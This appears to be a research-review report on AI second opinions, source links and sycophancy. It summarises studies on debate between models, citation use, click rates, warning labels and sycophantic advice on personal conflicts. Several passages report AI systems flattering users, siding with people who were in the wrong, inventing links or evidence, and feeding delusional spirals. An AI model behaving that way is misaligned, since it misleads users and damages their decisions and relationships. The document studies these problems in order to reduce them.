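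For Chinese speakers, by contrast, the only replies that reliably corrected them were those that affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly. This might reflect different expectations about polite disagreement. But the Chinese speakers were also better educated on average and saw different statements and replies, so the study can't isolate the effect of language. Developers of a multilingual product should test its wording in each language.

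Models often use the less effective style. Across seven models and five languages, about 65% of replies to false statements from students and professors contained some pushback, and usually fewer than half of those explicitly refuted the statement. When replies mixed agreement with pushback, the agreement tended to come first. A critic that writes this way may find the error but still leave the user misinformed.

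These findings suggest several rules for a critic's comments, at least in English and German:

- Open with the disagreement and name the claim. "Boiling will not make this soup safe" is clearer than "this may need some additional scrutiny".
- Leave out praise, and put any agreement after the correction. A reader who sees "heat does kill bacteria" first may stop there.
- Give the reason in a sentence, followed by what the user should do or check.
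- Keep it to a few lines. A long comment can bury the correction just as a long answer does.
- If the critic is unsure, it should name the missing fact. Vague wording leaves readers to guess whether the critic disagrees or is only being polite.

A comment that breaks these rules might read:

> Good point about heat killing bacteria! Some experts suggest boiling may not solve every problem with food left out overnight, so a little caution could be worthwhile.

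A better version would be:

> A second model gave a conflicting answer, that boiling will not make this soup safe because some bacteria leave toxins that survive it. It's best to check a food-safety agency's advice on cooked food left out overnight before eating the soup.

The better version opens by making the conflict clear without claiming that the second model must be right. This matters because the experiment used only false statements, so it did not measure how many people would have given up a true belief after an equally blunt but mistaken refutation.

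The study also found that starting a model's reply with "Wait a minute" made the model push back against false statements more often. In some cases it also pushed back against more true ones, so a designer who uses this method should measure false alarms as well.

### Two models on opposite sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

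Early results were mixed, according to a review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported more success with debaters who could read a text that the judges could not see. Debate helped both human and model judges, and it helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Other work found that without such a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting a model judge answer alone.

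A related design shows people the case for and against a claim without any exchange between the two sides. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Seeing both explanations made people less likely to follow a model's wrong explanation, but did not make them significantly more accurate than people who used a search engine.

Two newer studies measured what people believed before and after a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones". In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued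 for a randomly chosen side. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

Debate helped mainly by keeping participants from abandoning right answers. Among those who started with the right answer and low confidence, 12% switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 41% after talking with a single adviser. Among those who started with the right answer and high confidence, the figures were 13% and 27%. Participants who started with the wrong answer corrected it about equally often in both conditions, with no significant difference at any confidence level. Debate therefore raised RSR without a detectable change in RAIR.

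The experiments by Carro and colleagues were larger, with 507 people in all, and used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote short arguments for opposing statements. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser. The researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the participants held a false general belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting scores.

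The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, one group had only about 90 people and the other about 80, and with so few, the 9-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. Two other groups also read debates before moving on to group discussions. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

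People's confidence after a debate was a useful sign of whether they were right. When Carro and colleagues pooled their results, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Model judges were less dependable. With no beliefs assigned to it beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. A product therefore should not assume a model can settle a debate for the user.

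Both studies also compared debate with an unusually bad adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman and colleagues' session counts allow an estimate of how a better adviser would have done. Participants finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would be (0.7 × 84%) + (0.3 × 37%) = 70%, the same as with debate. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, it would be 79%.

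If an assistant is accurate, then, staging a debate on every question could make users less accurate, because it hides the answer the models would have given without assigned sides. If two models independently recommend throwing the soup out, asking one of them to defend boiling it would create a false controversy. A product should show opposing arguments only when the models disagree on their own, and each model should defend its original answer.

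### When a persuasive critic does harm

A critic does most harm when it is persuasive, often wrong and unopposed. When Rahman and colleagues' single adviser argued against participants who had started with the right answer, only 49% kept it. Among those with mainstream views, only 40% did. When the adviser argued for the right answer to participants who had started with the wrong one, 75% switched.

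These rates give a rough test of whether a critic is worth showing. Suppose users begin with the first answer, and the critic is right in a share *q* of the cases where it contradicts that answer. On yes-or-no questions, the expected change in accuracy for each disagreement is:

0.75*q* − 0.51(1 − *q*)

The result is positive only if *q* is above about 40%. The earlier section on independence estimated that a leading model would be right in about half of its disagreements with another leading model. At that rate, 100 critical comments would correct about 37 wrong answers and spoil about 25 right ones. A small, weak model would be right in only about one disagreement in eight, so 100 of its comments would correct about 9 wrong answers and spoil about 45 right ones.

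Rahman and colleagues' participants had no first answer from an assistant to compare with the adviser's case, so chat users may respond differently. But the calculation shows why a designer should not judge a critic by how often users follow it. More persuasive comments lead users to accept more criticism, both good and bad, so persuasiveness helps only if the critic is right often enough.

A sycophantic critic is particularly dangerous because, like a sycophantic panel member, it can give a hopeful user an excuse to ignore good advice. Its prompt therefore needs to restate the question neutrally, as with any other second opinion.

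Letting the first assistant reply should reduce the harm, since people in the debate sessions gave up right answers much less often than those who heard only one side. When a product shows two conflicting answers about the soup, it could add each model's response to the other's main point. Before launch, the designer should measure *q* for each subject the product covers and switch off the comments for subjects where the critic is wrong too often to help.

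## Adding source links that people can check

When a critic contradicts an assistant, the user has to choose between two models. A link to a source gives them a third option, which is to compare the answer with a page that neither model wrote. A link catches a wrong answer only if five things go right:

1. The page exists.
2. The page bears on the claim. If the claim is true, the page supports it. If the claim is false, the page covers the point closely enough for a reader to see that.
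3. The page does not repeat the model's mistake.
4. The user opens the page.
5. The user reads it correctly and drops the wrong answer.

Suppose the advice to boil the soup comes with a link to a government page about reheating leftovers. The page is real and accurate, but it covers food that went into the fridge soon after cooking. A user who opens it and finds a recommended reheating temperature may become more convinced that boiling works.

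Many answers have no links to open. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 people. ChatGPT searched the web for only about 6% of its replies, and less often for health questions than for travel questions. When given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 searched the web in response to 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 83%.

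Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, usually have sources, but *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found none in 327 of 3,481 overviews on medical questions. Overviews for longer, more complex and riskier questions were less likely to have sources.

### Whether the page exists and bears on the claim

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested more than 220,000 links from models released up to late 2025. They counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had never saved a copy. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of these links may once have worked. Among ten systems answering research questions, 5–18% of links did not open, including 3–13% that were invented. Agents that write long research reports invented links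 about twice as often as ordinary models with search. In a separate test on expert questions, 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on medicine were dead, compared with 4% on mathematics.

Dead links are the easiest fault to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and replacing bad ones, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. Invented links may also be getting rarer, since Amani and colleagues put their share at 1–2%.

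Links to real pages that do not support the claim are much more common. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had language models compare each claim with the pages that the assistant had found. The link directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases, depending on the platform. Other links in the same answer supported some of the rest. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims were supported only by pages that the assistant had found but never cited. About 15–20% had no support in any page. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of a sample of the models' judgements.

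An unsupported claim can still be true, but it deserves more suspicion. ChatGPT's unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, while claims that the adjacent link supported scored 3.47.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) distinguishes sentences that go beyond their sources from supported sentences that lack some or all of the citations they need. A missing citation makes a true claim harder to check, but a claim that goes beyond its source is more dangerous because the link makes it look checked.

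### Whether the page repeats the mistake

Support rates measure how faithfully an answer reflects its sources, so they cannot detect a mistake that comes from the source. If a blog wrongly recommends boiling old soup and the assistant repeats the advice with a link, the link still supports the claim.

Language models may have written some of the pages that assistants cite. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit of 712 queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in which an automatic detector classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-written. It also describes an audit in which AI Overviews on subjects such as health and money cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after allowing for search ranking. Such detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate, but an AI-written page may well contain the misconception that the user is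 trying to check.

Searching does not always improve the first answer either. Amani and colleagues reran the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, this time with search turned off. GPT-5.3's factual accuracy score was higher with search (3.50) than without it (2.81), but Claude Sonnet 4.6's was slightly lower (3.29 with search, 3.41 without). A model graded the answers, and its scores were within one point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time, so Claude's small drop means little.

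### How often people open links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. They clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of their visits to search pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to search pages without a summary.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The difference in clicks on results remained after they allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they could not establish that the summaries caused it. The 1% figure is slightly too low, because the researchers tracked only the first three links in each summary.

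The most recent large dataset on chat covers US desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that people went on to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Nearly three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never went on to an outside website from it during those ten months. Many sessions involved no web search and may have offered no links, so the 5.4% is not a click rate for links. Visits were more common when people were also browsing sites for software developers (13.6%) or academic research (12.9%). Habits may have changed since, because ChatGPT's search function was new then and its use has grown a great deal.

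People open few links even when asked to check answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every assistant, with the highest rates on ChatGPT (about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking). Most satisfaction ratings were still above 4 out of 5.

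### What people do with good sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links help people reject wrong answers. In a preregistered experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly.

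For each question, participants saw a prepared reply from a fictional assistant called Theta. The reply gave an answer alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Each participant saw all four kinds of reply twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the links but not search the web, and they never learned which answers were right. The table gives the share of participants who answered correctly.

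| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. This is a better result than in the film-review experiments, where second opinions lowered reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

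However, the improvement was modest. Assistants nearly always explain their answers, so the most relevant comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. When Theta was wrong, adding sources raised accuracy from 17.2% to 23.1%, but more than three quarters of participants still followed the wrong answer.

Removing the explanation would help people reject wrong answers but also make them reject more right ones. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the table's rates imply that users would be right 74% of the time with both sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources only. Sources alone would be better only if the assistant were right less than about 57% of the time.

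These sources were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from the search engine Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate. So the links largely met the first three conditions for being useful before the experiment began, and links in ordinary products would probably help less.

Participants opened at least one link in 25.8% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so reading the source may not explain the whole difference. Even with a good source open, 63% ended up with the wrong answer. Checking the sources may have been too much work for a reader in a hurry. The links given with a right answer to the Brazil question, for example, led to population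 statistics, where people had to find two figures and calculate the share.

People may do better when someone is watching. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call. They checked sources in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and avoided the mistake in 7 of them.

Contradictions inside the reply also helped people notice errors without clicking a link. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the Brazil question and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants were right 30.3% of the time after a self-contradictory explanation and 16.7% after a consistent one. The contradictions were unplanned and occurred on only three questions, which may simply have been easier. The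 result still suggests that people notice conflicting evidence more easily when it is in the text they are already reading.

### Links that persuade without being opened

A link can make an answer look more credible to people who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw citations drawn at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

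Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by only about 0.13 points, which could be due to chance, so the figures only weakly support their claim that citations raise trust even when they are random.

Participants checked the citations on 9.8% of the answers that had them, and "checking" meant hovering the mouse over a number to see the web address. Trust was lower when people checked, but checking may not be the cause, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to look. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much (7.55) as answers with no citations.

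A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that bad links can persuade. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had a representative sample of 4,927 US adults view AI search results on nine topics, such as how often adults need vaccines. Reference links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links increased both as much as valid links did.

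Both studies relied on what people reported, and reported trust is a poor predictor of what people do. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when Theta was wrong, sources without an explanation raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though fewer people followed Theta's answer. People who didn't open the links were also right slightly more often than people who had no links (24.2% against 19.5%). It is therefore unclear whether unopened links increase over-reliance, so designers should test for it.

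### How many wrong answers the links catch

The rates for the five conditions multiply, so a low rate for any one of them limits the overall rate. The next table shows how many of 1,000 wrong answers with a link would meet each condition in turn. The rates are illustrative, and each applies only to the cases that passed the row above.

| Condition | Assumed rate | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|
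| The page exists | 95% | 950 |
| It covers the claim closely enough to expose the mistake | 70% | 665 |
| It does not repeat the mistake | 80% | 532 |
| The user opens it | 10% | 53 |
| The user sees the mistake and rejects the answer | 40% | 21 |

With the links, people catch 21 of the 1,000 wrong answers, about 2%. The 70% and 80% are guesses. The 10% lies between Pew's 1% and the 26% in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The 40% is close to the 37% of people in that experiment who opened links and answered correctly when Theta was wrong. It is probably too high, because some of those people would have rejected the answer anyway. If only the 13-point gap between people who opened links and people who did not is due to the sources, the links help people catch about 7 wrong answers instead of 21.

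Even if every page existed, covered the claim and was free of the mistake, the total would rise only from 21 to 40. With the pages as they are, the total would be 55 if 26% of users opened the link, and 2 at Pew's 1%. If the relevant passage were already on the screen and half of users read it, the total would be about 106.

The total is small enough for a side effect to cancel it. If the presence of links alone led users to accept 30 wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected, the links would do more harm than good. A second model with the correlated errors assumed earlier would disagree with about 700 of the 1,000 wrong answers, and the user would see the disagreement without clicking. But it would also disagree with many right answers, so the user would still need evidence to decide which model was right. Links may be most useful after a disagreement, when the user has a reason to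 check them.

### Quoting the passage beside the claim

Since so few people open links, the product can bring the evidence to them. With an invented quotation, the display for the soup could read:

The assistant claims that boiling the soup for ten minutes will make it safe. A food-safety agency's page on leftovers reads, "Throw away cooked food that has been at room temperature overnight. Reheating may not destroy toxins that bacteria have already produced."

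The user can see the conflict without opening anything or searching a long page. The link should still be there for anyone who wants the context.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models were much worse at locating the exact evidence within a document than at citing the right document. Matching their quotations to real passages improved the evidence they found, but the passages then fitted the claims less well. A product should therefore use a simple text comparison to confirm that the quotation appears on the page, and a model that did not write the answer to judge whether the quotation settles the claim.

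Too many quotations can also discourage checking. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that split answers about scientific papers into claims, matched each with evidence and marked those without support. Twenty-six researchers used this interface and a version with ordinary citations to edit text that a model had written. They trusted the model less with the detailed interface, but relied on the model's text just as much. They appreciated the detail but found the screen cluttered, and they were short of time. Chat users are likely to have even less patience, so one or two quotations on the points that matter are probably better than one for every sentence.

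### Placing links at doubtful claims

In July 2025, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in the sample that Ouyang and Narechania collected. Few users will open that many pages, and they aren't told which one matters. A list of references at the end is even harder to use because readers have to work out which source belongs to which claim, as *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) points out.

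A link is more useful beside a claim that is both doubtful and important to the decision. If the two models disagree, the link belongs beside the claim they disagree about. In the soup example, they disagree about whether boiling destroys the toxins. A source showing that bacteria grow in warm food would be easy to find but would not help the user decide. The link's text can tell the user what to look for, as in "What the agency advises about toxins and reheating".

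Colour-coding claims by the model's confidence is a less promising way to direct attention. Li and Aral found that this lowered people's trust whether the colour marked high or low confidence. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, because a convincing explanation may leave people with less reason to check. Their participants opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation, but the difference could be due to chance.

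### Finding sources with a separate search

Some systems write the answer first and then look for pages to cite. Ding and colleagues found their relevant citations this way, by searching Google for the text of ChatGPT's answer. Such links may support the answer without testing it, so the product should instead search with the neutrally restated question, as it would for a second opinion.

Using a different company's search tool can widen the range of sources. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were the most common sites in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but were absent from Claude's. *User First Intelligence* describes an audit of 11,500 queries in which the sources from Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini had an average overlap below 0.2, where 1 would mean identical lists. Official guidance should still come first where it exists.

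If the search finds a reliable page that contradicts the first answer, the product should show that page before any that agree. If it finds nothing that addresses the claim, "No source found for this claim" is more useful than a loosely related link, because the link would remove the warning that a missing source gives. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it came without sources.

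## Correcting sycophantic advice on personal questions

A user can check a food-safety page to find out whether boiling makes old soup safe, but they can't look up whether they treated a friend fairly. Suppose a user, worn out after a hard week, cancelled on a friend's birthday dinner an hour before it started, and the friend hasn't answered their messages since. The user asks an assistant whether the friend is overreacting, and it replies that everyone needs rest and that a good friend would understand.

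That may be right, but the friend might say that this was the third cancellation in a row, or that they had paid a deposit for the table. Neither the assistant nor a second model given the same account would have that information.

### No answer key and only one side

Because personal questions often lack agreed correct answers, researchers usually measure sycophancy against other people's opinions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who is in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

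The readers' votes are a reasonable standard, but the voters had also heard only one side. Cheng and colleagues replied to a critic of their methods that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point", according to an extract on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026).

People who take personal problems to chatbots have noticed the one-sidedness too. Young US adults interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) worried that a chatbot would act confidently on one person's account and make the absent person a villain. For *ASIDE* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues interviewed 14 people who had used AI after arguing with a partner by text. One said her partner's AI had "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict" after hearing only his version.

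A second model can imagine the friend's side, but its guess may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite 25 experiments in which people understood others better after getting their perspective directly, but not after trying to imagine it. A model that has never heard from the friend is probably in much the same position as the people who only imagined the other person's perspective.

### The effects of one agreeable conversation

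Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, people imagined having written one of the Reddit posts and read one reply that either supported their actions or agreed with the readers who blamed them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

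The table shows how the sycophantic groups differed from the others, in points on that scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, with a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

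The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where sycophancy raised people's sense of being right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. That is still a lot for one short conversation. The style of the reply and its supposed source made no detectable difference, but sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. If a product presents a second opinion as independent and the second model also flatters the user, the model's apparent neutrality may make the flattery more convincing.

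These are intentions people reported straight after a conversation, not actual apologies. Being less willing to apologise isn't always a mistake, since some participants in the live experiment may have been in the right. Because everyone received one kind of advice or the other, the experiments can't show whether sycophantic advice is worse than no advice.

People who heard a less agreeable reply were more willing to make amends, which is encouraging for second opinions. But they heard that reply instead of the agreeable one, while a second opinion would usually come after the user has been told that they did nothing wrong.

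In a preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a second opinion could add the other person's perspective.

### Three weeks of agreement

Most people who confide in an assistant do so more than once, so for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. One group talked to a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, one to a neutral version and one to a version that challenged them. A fourth group had no conversations.

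People generally preferred friends and family to AI for help with personal problems, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20), although it spent about as much time with other people. These effects are small, and nobody knows whether they would grow over months of use.

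In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect more effort in getting someone close to them to understand the problem (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26). This is another reason not to rely on a request button alone.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This seems to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, but both may be correct, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right. The comparison groups also differed. The neutral chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment neither agreed nor disagreed, while the non-sycophantic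 replies to the imagined conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' study sided against the participant. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from this criticism rather than from sycophancy. If so, a second opinion that only lists points on both sides will do less than one that states any disagreement.

### When an agreeable assistant made choices less extreme

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found more reassuring results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which compared advice from an assistant with no advice. They gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much money to invest in a fund, how much to give a stranger and whether to support an economic policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary or a more sycophantic assistant, each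 running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary assistant was somewhat sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic assistant supported the participant's leaning in 77% of its considerations and had no detectable effect on how far apart people's choices were. In an accompanying survey, 82% of 249 researchers had predicted that chats with a sycophantic assistant would push people further apart.

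Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even an agreeable assistant mentions things people have overlooked. The 38% of considerations that opposed a participant's leaning may have mattered more than the supportive ones, which the participant had probably thought of already.

Both sets of experiments found that more sycophancy leaves people closer to their starting view. Much of their apparent conflict arises because Cheng and colleagues compared agreeable advice with less agreeable advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. The topics also differed. Someone deciding how much to invest has little to defend, whereas someone who has let a friend down may be looking for reassurance. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake. Neither team compared an ordinary assistant with no assistant for people in a real personal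 conflict, so an ordinary assistant's overall effect in such conflicts remains uncertain.

They also found that the share of supporting arguments in a reply predicted the assistant's effect on choices better than its agreeableness did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. Adding the considerations that a one-sided reply left out is therefore likely to help more than removing its compliments.

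### How much agreement people want

Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. To test whether people would choose differently after trying the alternatives, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels and in random order, and then pick one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

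But people don't seem to want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic assistant slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one and slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5).

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one mildly sycophantic, one strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary one with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the four. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and the sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary one.

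These results suggest that people dislike an assistant that agrees with them less than they are used to, but gain little from one that agrees more. The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants did, so its high ratings are consistent with this. A second opinion that disagrees will probably get low ratings even when it helps, and a company that adjusts it to earn more thumbs-up reactions could make it sycophantic too.

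Disagreement that gets low ratings can still have an effect. In the policy discussions, the accuracy-first version was more likely than the ordinary version to lower people's confidence. It had no detectable effect on how often they switched opinion, but with about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

Some users have good reasons to want support. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines discussions on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and finds that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often looked for affirming replies. It argues against removing sycophancy altogether. A product can still separate sympathy from endorsement. For example, it can acknowledge that a user was exhausted without telling them that their friend has no right to be upset.

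### What warning labels change

A warning costs less to provide than a second opinion, and lawmakers in California and New York have considered labels for AI companions. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three labels in a preregistered trial with 2,610 people. Participants discussed a real conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, while the others saw one in a banner above the chat throughout.

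The mildest label said only that the chatbot was an AI, not a human. A stronger one added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also warned of harm to relationships and well-being. The table gives the effects of the two stronger labels, compared with no label, as Cohen's *d*.

| Outcome | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy and harm label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
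| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Willingness to repair | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |

The mildest label had no detectable effect. The stronger ones made people think a little less of the chatbot, but did not reliably change how they judged their own behaviour or what they planned to do about the conflict. Jones and colleagues found a similar gap on factual questions, where many people followed an adviser they had rated as unreliable.

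The labels may still have a small benefit. The 95% confidence intervals for feeling in the right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, which are larger than the 0.15 the researchers had decided in advance would matter. But the effects on trust were also small, and a product that relied on these labels would leave most of the problem in place.

This matters for second opinions because some work much like a label. A user who reads that "a second model found this reply one-sided" learns something about the assistant but nothing about the cancelled dinner, and may trust the assistant less while still thinking that the friend is overreacting. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings may fail because people doubt that the risk applies to them. A comment about the user's own conversation might work better, especially if it mentions what the friend may have expected that evening.

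The labels also left people feeling just as understood by the chatbot as before. The researchers think this feeling may be what makes the chatbot's advice persuasive. If so, arguing that the chatbot isn't objective would not address the source of its influence.

### Delusional spiralling

Repeated agreement can have much worse results than a missed apology. In delusional spiralling, a person becomes dangerously confident in an outlandish belief over a long series of conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases. The paper uses a simulation to test whether this could happen to a user who reasons perfectly.

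The simulated user wants to know which of two statements is true and starts at 50% for each. In every round:

1. The user states one of the two views, choosing each as often as their current belief in it would suggest.
2. The chatbot sees two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial reply reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
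4. The user treats the report as impartial and updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

Each report multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so a user who receives twelve more reports for the false statement than for the true one will be more than 99% sure of the false one. Chandra and colleagues define this level of confidence in a false statement as a catastrophic spiral.

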